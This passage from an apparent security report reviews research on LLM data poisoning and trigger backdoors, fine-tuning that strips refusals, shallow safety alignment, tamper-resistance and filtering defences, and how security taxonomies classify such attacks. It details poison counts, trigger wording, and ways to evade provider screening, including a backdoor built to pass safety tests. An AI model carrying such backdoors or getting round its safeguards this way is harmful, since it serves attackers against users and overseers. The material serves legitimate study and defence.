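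In their largest experiments, they pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. Including repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. In a related experiment, they resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

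Neither of these backdoors is misuse. Souly and colleagues chose them partly because a jailbreak backdoor cannot be measured during pre-training. A model without safety training will continue harmful text anyway, so there is no refusal to bypass.

Their fine-tuning experiments did produce misuse. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that already refused harmful requests, and trained it on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests that contained the trigger and were paired with harmful answers. After training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, one model complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all of those without it. When the trigger was slightly wrong, the model refused 93% of the time.

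Adding clean data barely helped. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for n training examples, of which β were poisoned:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. The attacker could make up the difference with three or four more examples, even though the dataset is 100 times larger. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

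The pre-training experiments show the same thing on a larger scale. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training data | Poisoned data | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data is almost 22 times smaller for the larger model, but the attacker has done the same amount of work. Matching the smaller model's percentage in the larger model's data would have taken about 5,400 documents. A percentage is a poor measure of the attacker's effort because it falls whenever the developer adds clean text. A bigger dataset also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

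*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes, however, that the figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour in fairly small models, and does not prove that so few could teach a frontier model something complicated. Attack success also depends on which examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the model, the clean data and the trigger fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% across three kinds of backdoor. Some examples duplicate one another's effect and others reinforce it, so a developer who tests a randomly chosen set may badly underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve.

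The rule may also be weaker for preference ratings. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, training twice on data that was 3% poisoned had less effect than training once on data that was 5% poisoned, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. This may be because the second pass only repeated the same prompts.

An attacker who posts poisoned documents on the open web must also allow for those that never reach the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates these losses for text posted in website comments. Of 181,857 web pages sampled, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of one open training dataset. At these rates, about 0.13% of the pages an attacker tried would put a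 poisoned document into the data. Getting 250 documents in would therefore require trying about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do.

### Whether backdoors survive safety training

A jailbreak backdoor planted in pre-training has to survive the later stages in which the developer teaches the model to refuse, and in the most direct test it did not. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to make the models helpful and safe. Backdoors that produced gibberish or revealed the prompt survived, as did a bias towards particular products. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. But with the jailbreak trigger, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean ones.

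The trigger still affected those models, often making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour, so a stronger model might learn it.

Evidence about backdoors planted after pre-training is more mixed. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then tried to remove them. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the backdoors could resist supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. But Hubinger's team had fine-tuned the models on large amounts of malicious data, which few outside attackers could do.

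Souly and colleagues found their backdoors easier to remove. Fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples reduced the success of their jailbreak backdoor almost to zero. They simulated safety training against the language-switching backdoor by showing models German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

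Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, show that later training can suppress a backdoor without fully erasing it, and that a little more poison can revive it, so developers should not take too much comfort from such training. They poisoned the instruction-tuning data of four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. With 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, the trigger obtained harmful answers more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training then reduced that almost to zero. But when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples and also up to 1% of the preference pairs, the success rate after preference optimisation was close to 100%.

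Sanderson and colleagues also found that, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 5% of the preference data used for RLHF achieved little unless they poisoned the instruction data too. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data in both stages for simplicity, but say that their attack also works when the instruction data is clean. The two teams used different models and training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

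The strongest evidence that a pre-training backdoor can survive later training comes from an attack that is not misuse. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for three small models, then trained the models on clean data to be agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was a type of file path that might appear in a user's own request. The largest model, with four billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests containing the trigger, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. The attack is an integrity violation because these backdoors make the agent act against its own user.

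The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some showed a conversation in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, while others stated, in the style of technical documentation, that the trigger called for the command. After all the clean training, the conversations achieved 3.2% in the largest model, compared with 92.7% for the statements. Zhang and colleagues used conversations for their jailbreak backdoor, so their negative result might not hold for statements.

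Jailbreak backdoors may be more fragile, however, because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor teaches. The clean training in Hu and colleagues' experiment taught the agents to use a computer and put little pressure on them to unlearn the planted rule.

It is also unclear whether larger models are always more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for certain companies, found that instruction tuning removed more of the bias in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion.

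### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because their backdoors did not persist through realistic safety training. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test websites, to avoid harming anyone, and their estimate of successful posts may include automated ones that real sites would block. The experiments therefore show that each step is plausible, but not that anyone has carried out all of them against a commercial model.

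The only case of poisoning outside research in Marchal and colleagues' survey was the artists' image-altering tool, which is not misuse. But an absence of reported jailbreak backdoors would be weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and an attacker has good reason to keep the trigger secret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check which survive. This would show how vulnerable commercial models are before an attack occurs.

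### Defences

Cryptographic hashes let developers detect web pages that have changed since a dataset's publisher recorded them. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the publisher lists a hash for each page, a developer who downloads the page later can check that it still matches. If an attacker has bought a lapsed domain and replaced its pages, the new pages will fail the check. Vassilev and colleagues call this a "basic integrity check". It can't detect poison that was already on the page when the publisher calculated the hash, or show whether a rater was honest.

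Data filtering aims to remove the poison itself, but Vassilev and colleagues concede that finding it in a large dataset "may be very difficult". Graf and colleagues' filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with ordinary comments, so they were mostly rejecting poor web pages, poisoned or not. Filters also have to be extremely thorough because the attacker needs so few documents. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents still lets 250 through.

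In pre-training data, jailbreak poison may be easier to spot than other kinds of poison, because a toxicity filter could flag the harmful answers it contains. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that the developers of one open dataset did not apply such a filter to Wikipedia. Filtering hardly works in preference data, because developers deliberately collect harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse them.

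The remaining option is to look for the trigger in the finished model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines a model's parameters without running it. On two small models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by training the model so that the rule for selecting the most likely trigger no longer picks up the signal. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found text resembling the trigger in several backdoored models. In one, whose jailbreak backdoor was activated by lines from Shakespeare, the method suggested role-play in archaic language. That would give an investigator a useful lead, but none of the suggested prompts set off the backdoor.

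Vassilev and colleagues say that detecting such flaws requires new approaches. They mention research on finding backdoors inside a model and on counteracting triggers as they arrive, but advise designers to treat any model as an untrusted component. For misuse, that means not relying on trained refusals alone. A separate filter on the model's output still works when a trigger switches off the refusals, unless the owner built the filter from the same poisoned model or data.

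## Removing restrictions by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning circumvention is further training to remove a model's refusals. It is more direct than poisoning training data, which depends on a developer collecting the poisoned examples, because the attacker chooses the training data and decides when to stop.

Attackers can fine-tune a model through a hosted service or by downloading an open-weight model. In a hosted service, the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on its own servers, so the developer can screen the examples and test the copy before the customer uses it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model trains it on their own computer, where the developer can't check the examples or the resulting model.

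### Why a few examples are enough

Because the model already has most of the relevant knowledge from pre-training, the extra training only has to make it more willing to answer.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to remove a model's restrictions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's hosted service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

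Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's parameters were updated only five times when it was fine-tuned on ten examples.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
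| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.

The models complied with kinds of request that were not in the training examples. According to a policy brief on the experiments from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), this suggests that the training removed a general safeguard and revealed behaviour that was already there.

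The last two rows of the table involve no attacker, and so no misuse. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that a company might use to make a model more helpful, yet training on them also made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have partly erased what the models learned in safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with safety training. The safeguards weakened unevenly, and those against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

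Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped in both situations. Mixing 100 of them with the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 500 to the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but neither mixture restored the original level of safety.

Both models are now obsolete, and the percentages don't show what a hosted service would allow today. The lasting result is that 100 or fewer examples were enough to undo most of the safety training, for which developers had used thousands or millions.

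### How hosted services screen fine-tuning

A provider can check the training data, the finished model and the answers the model gives once it is in use. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists all three as current defences.

In 2023, OpenAI's check on training data flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples, although GPT-4 classified every one as harmful when the researchers asked it to judge them. The check appears to have become stricter since. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, an August 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file for breaking its usage policies, even though the company's public moderation tool had checked every example and flagged none. One complaint cannot show how accurate the stricter check is, and the file may have been harmless.

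OpenAI also tests the model after training. The forum post *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* includes a customer's log from May 2026 in which the service checks a newly trained model against the usage policies by testing its refusals, although the test kept crashing. Microsoft describes a similar process for Azure. The job fails if the training data contains harmful content above a set severity. If training goes ahead, Microsoft tests the resulting model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

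Researchers have shown that attackers can evade data screening, so the later checks matter.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. OpenAI does not present the closure there as a safety measure, but the closure will remove this route to model control for ordinary OpenAI customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, so any that lost their refusals before the closure could remain in use.

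Other companies still offer the service. Tessl, a software company, names Google's Vertex AI, for Gemini models, and Amazon Bedrock, for Claude.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A year after the first experiments, some of the same researchers proposed an explanation for them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. Suppose x is a harmful request and h is a harmful answer made up of the tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The probability that the model gives this answer is

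P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Safety training can bring the product close to zero by making the first token very unlikely. The second factor may stay close to 1, in which case a model that produces the first token will complete the answer.

The researchers looked for this pattern in the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, Google's open-weight family. The safety-trained models began about 96% of their responses to harmful requests with one or two stock phrases. When the researchers started the base models' answers with a phrase of this kind, those models became nearly as safe, despite having no safety training. The most effective phrase cut the harmfulness rate of the Llama-2 base model from 68.6% to 2.1% and that of the Gemma base model from 85.4% to 1.0%.

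They then measured how far safety training had changed the models at each position in a harmful answer. At position k, they compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained model, π_aligned, with those of the base model, π_base, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎)),

where y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before position k. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

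The usual training methods give a model few chances to learn to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write refusals that start at the beginning of the answer, and hardly anyone would write an answer that gives harmful instructions for a sentence and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

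This would explain some jailbreaks. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Prefix injection and optimisation attacks such as GCG are designed to achieve the same effect by making the model more likely to begin its answer cooperatively.

Fine-tuning can change how a model begins its response by changing the model's parameters instead of the prompt. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and found that the first tokens produced the largest errors, and therefore the largest corrections to the model. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions for the opening tokens changed far more than those for later tokens. On this account, refusal depends mostly on the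 first few tokens, and once a jailbreak or fine-tuning gets past it, the model continues much as its base version would.

Two attempted repairs provide stronger evidence than these measurements because, in each, researchers changed the supposed cause and looked for an effect. In one, they trained Llama-2 on 256 examples of answers that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, along with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The attack success rate with five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. GCG's success rate on one set of requests fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model also became somewhat harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still worked.

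The other repair was a method of fine-tuning that strongly limits changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limits changes to later ones. With this constraint, training Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples gave a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint also reduced the damage from harmless training data, and the models usually learned their new tasks about as well as without it. A hosted service could impose such a method on its customers, but someone training their own copy of an open-weight model could leave it out.

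Developers can also make safety training deeper with other methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly throughout the answer than standard preference optimisation. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models became more robust when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer.

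The best technical argument for grouping jailbreaks with fine-tuning circumvention is that both exploit shallow safety training, but this does not cover every jailbreak. If a model fails to recognise a harmful request because it is in a rare language or a cipher, the weakness is in how the model interprets the prompt. Deeper safety training will then help only if the model recognises the answer as harmful while writing it.

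The argument applies only partly to poisoning. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on harmful requests that contained a trigger, mixed with refusals of requests without it. After ordinary fine-tuning, requests with the trigger succeeded 90.9% of the time on Llama-2 and 82.3% on Gemma. Protecting the first five tokens reduced these rates to 10.9% and 1.9%. A jailbreak backdoor added to an already safe model therefore seems to work largely through the opening words of the response.

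The constraint would not help against a backdoor planted in pre-training, which is present before the model learns any refusals, shallow or deep. It would not help if the poison were in the safety data either, because the method is meant to preserve the safety-trained model, which would already contain the backdoor. Attacks in the misuse class are united by the attacker's objective, and only some of them share this mechanism.

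### What happens after a developer releases the weights

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) divides defences against harmful fine-tuning into those that a developer applies before release, during fine-tuning or after fine-tuning. The last two require control over the fine-tuning, which the provider of a hosted service has. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on publishing the parameters, so they must build any lasting protection into the parameters beforehand or decide that the model is acceptable without it.

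OpenAI took the second approach with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that anyone assessing such a release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports those tests on the larger version. It assumes an attacker who has expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

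They first trained the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, did not fall much.

Next they tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would not have found out what the model knew. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

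In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Its scores on harder puzzles improved slightly, by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it never completed an attack from start to finish in simulated networks.

The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

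This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, although the company was assessing its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was small and that further pre-training might have achieved more. They also compared the altered gpt-oss with other, unaltered open-weight models, which probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. A more serious problem is that if each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases in danger could lead to a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

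### Making safeguards harder to remove

The alternative is tamper resistance, which means designing a model so that further training cannot easily remove its safeguards. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses after them. Another, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

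Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five hardened variants. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and used 40 trials to search for the most damaging settings. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 based on whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

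That limit matters because a damaged model can look dangerous without being much use to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the accuracy of the most harmful-looking version of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Larger size did not protect models either. In smaller trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version.

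The defences achieved little. A published model hardened with TAR had a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the unprotected version's, but even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and most of the defences barely changed the harm scores. Some worked against a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harm score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full attack, every tuned defence still allowed a harm score of at least 0.82. A defence that stops a careless attacker may have some value, but anyone can download the model and keep trying.

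Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that TAR and SEAM could also fail against methods that take less compute and involve no fine-tuning, because the models still had the harmful knowledge they refused to share.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list. The stricter version discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents. A less strict version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1%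 of the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured knowledge of the subject with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model does not see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not fall.

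The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by safety training alone. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it soon undid circuit breaking, another defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

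These results are much better than those of the defences in *TamperBench*, but that paper did not test filtering, so nobody has compared filtering with those defences under the same attacks. *TamperBench* also cites a review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while the best defence in outside tests withstood several hundred. The 10,000-step figure for *Deep Ignorance* comes from the models' developers.

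Filtering has a more basic weakness, because a model can use information it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. Filtering is also better suited to withholding specialised facts than to preventing insults or fraudulent emails, which a model could write using ordinary language skills.

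Reducing the amount of dangerous text in pre-training data may achieve much less than removing it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when pre-training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that halving the data made gpt-oss less capable in biology.

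### Whose restrictions does a downloader remove?

NIST's definition of misuse refers to restrictions set by the system's owner. In a hosted service, the provider sets the restrictions and runs the system, so a customer who removes them by fine-tuning is clearly circumventing the owner's restrictions. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs their own system, so it is less clear whose restrictions they are removing.

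"Owner" could naturally mean whoever runs the system, but this reading conflicts with the rest of the taxonomy. Under it, removing the refusals from a model on your own laptop would be a change to your own settings and could not be misuse, even if you meant to use the model for fraud. The fraud itself would be harmful use. But Vassilev and colleagues give "openly accessible model weights" as an example of model control and say that attackers use this capability for fine-tuning circumvention. If the person running a model were always its owner, most such attacks on open-weight models would not count as misuse.

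The owner could instead be the developer who put the restriction into the model, wherever a copy of the model runs. This reading fits NIST's examples better. It also fits NIST's description of the attack as removing "model-level safety interventions", since trained refusals are stored in the parameters and so are in every copy. Awkwardly, it makes anyone who deliberately removes refusals an attacker, including Hossain and colleagues in their experiments, or a poisons centre that wants straight answers about overdoses. Calling them attackers would not mean that they did wrong, as with the Amazon researchers who jailbroke Fable 5.

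A compromise is to treat the developer as the owner but count the removal as misuse only if the developer has not permitted it, since changing a restriction with its author's permission is hardly circumvention. But a developer may permit modification in general without mentioning refusals, and the classification would then depend on how the licence is interpreted. Two attacks could use the same method on similar models and be classified differently because of licence terms that had no effect on either attack.

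The developer reading works best for a security record because it keeps the attack in the class where NIST put it. The record should also state that the attacker ran their own copy and whether the licence allowed the change. Otherwise, a reader might assume that the attacker compromised a service that other people use.

On this reading, using a downloaded model is not misuse if somebody else has already removed its refusals, because no refusal is left to bypass. Wallace and colleagues note that such "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. A company that adds its own filter to an open-weight model owns that restriction, and a customer who bypasses it commits misuse against the company's system.

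Some harmful fine-tuning removes no restriction. The original gpt-oss did not refuse any of the tasks in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so training it to do them better would not be misuse, even if a criminal did it. Fine-tuning is harder to classify when the model's training data was filtered. If the developer left out a subject for safety, training the model on it arguably defeats a "model-level safety intervention", but the same training would be ordinary teaching if the subject was missing only because the developer had little text about it.

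### The boundary with poisoning

Fine-tuning circumvention and poisoning can involve the same harmful examples and produce similar models. They differ in who controls the training and who is meant to use the resulting model.

| What happens | Who controls the training | Who is meant to use the result | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer trains a hosted model on harmful examples | The customer | The customer | Fine-tuning circumvention |
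| Someone removes an open model's refusals and publishes it as "uncensored" | The person who alters it | People who want a model without refusals | Fine-tuning circumvention |
| An outsider plants harmful examples in a company's training data | The company | The company's users | Data poisoning |
| Someone hides a backdoor in an open model and offers it as an ordinary one | The person who alters it | Developers who do not know about the backdoor | Model poisoning |

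Control here means choosing what the model learns from. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model chooses the examples and receives the model, although the provider owns the computers and may reject the data. A data poisoner supplies only some of the examples, and the developer chooses the rest.

The intended user matters most when the attacker has altered the parameters directly, as in the second and last rows. Someone who publishes an "uncensored" model tells users what has changed, whereas a model poisoner relies on users not knowing.

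Fine-tuning circumvention can include a backdoor. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues acted as a customer who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it, so a provider that tested the model in the normal way could easily have approved it. This is still fine-tuning circumvention because the customer chose all the training data and would be the one to use the trigger. The customer adds the backdoor to deceive the provider.

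If an employee slips harmful examples into a dataset that their employer is about to use for fine-tuning, the attack is data poisoning rather than misuse, because the employer controls the training and does not know about the examples. This is true even if the employee intends to use the weakened model personally.

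## How other security taxonomies classify the same attacks

A company that records an attack as misuse under NIST's taxonomy may have to record it again under another, because its auditors, customers and security software may not use NIST's. The taxonomies give mostly the same account of how the attacks work, but NIST's sorts them by the attacker's objective, while others sort them by the attacker's method, the risk to an application, the flaw in a product or the resulting harm.

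Three attacks show how the taxonomies differ: a subscriber jailbreaks a chatbot, an outsider poisons training data to plant a backdoor that switches off refusals, and someone fine-tunes a downloaded model to remove its refusals. All three are misuse under NIST's 2025 definition.

### Where each scheme puts the three attacks

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. It borrows its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking, in which a tactic is the attacker's immediate purpose and a technique is a way of achieving it. The technique closest to misuse has its own entry, MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*. (LLM stands for large language model.)

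OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the most serious risks to software built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, ranks the most serious risks to agents.

Security teams also use two older systems that cover all kinds of software. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake that make a product vulnerable, and Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each known flaw in a particular product.

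Two other schemes are based on harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository divides risks into domains, such as discrimination and malicious actors, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

The table gives the nearest entry in each scheme. MITRE and OWASP explicitly mention jailbreaks and fine-tuning that removes refusals, but many of the other placements are matters of judgement.

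| Scheme and date | Jailbreak | Backdoor that disables refusals | Fine-tune that removes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 | Misuse (NISTAML.04), usually with prompt injection (NISTAML.018) | Misuse (NISTAML.04); the index has backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) only under integrity and privacy | Misuse (NISTAML.04); no code for the method |
| MITRE ATLAS, current text | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065), then LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020), then Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) |
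| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, August 2026 | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), if the target is an agent | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | No close entry |
| CWE | Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting (CWE-1427, added November 2024) | Trapdoor (CWE-510), by analogy | No close entry |
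| CVE | Numbers for individual flaws only | Numbers for individual flaws only | Numbers for individual flaws only |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, as MIT applied it in June 2026 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2), or malicious actors (4) if harm follows | The same | The same |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Malicious use, if harm follows | The same | The same |

### A jailbreak as a step in a longer attack

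NIST defines getting round the restriction as the attacker's objective, while MITRE treats it as a step towards something else. Attackers may jailbreak a model for "defense evasion", so that it reveals information or writes harmful content, or for "privilege escalation", so that an agent uses its tools on their behalf. They may also turn an agent into a command-and-control channel, which an intruder uses to send orders to computers inside a victim's network.

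These purposes correspond to several NIST objectives. Obtaining harmful content is misuse. Obtaining confidential information is a privacy compromise and often misuse as well. Taking over an agent's tools could be misuse, an integrity violation or both, depending on what the agent then does.

MITRE's ATLAS organises attacks by the stages of an intrusion, in which the attacker prepares, gains access, extends it and does damage. A defender who recognises one stage may be able to block the next. Even a simple jailbreak falls under two entries, because a separate entry, *LLM Prompt Crafting*, covers writing the prompt and refining it until it works consistently. An attacker can do this on someone else's model, so the target's owner may see only the finished prompt.

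ATLAS and ATT&CK together could give every step of the 2025 espionage campaign its own code, from the cover story to the data theft. "Misuse" covers only the cover story and the division of the work into innocent-looking tasks.

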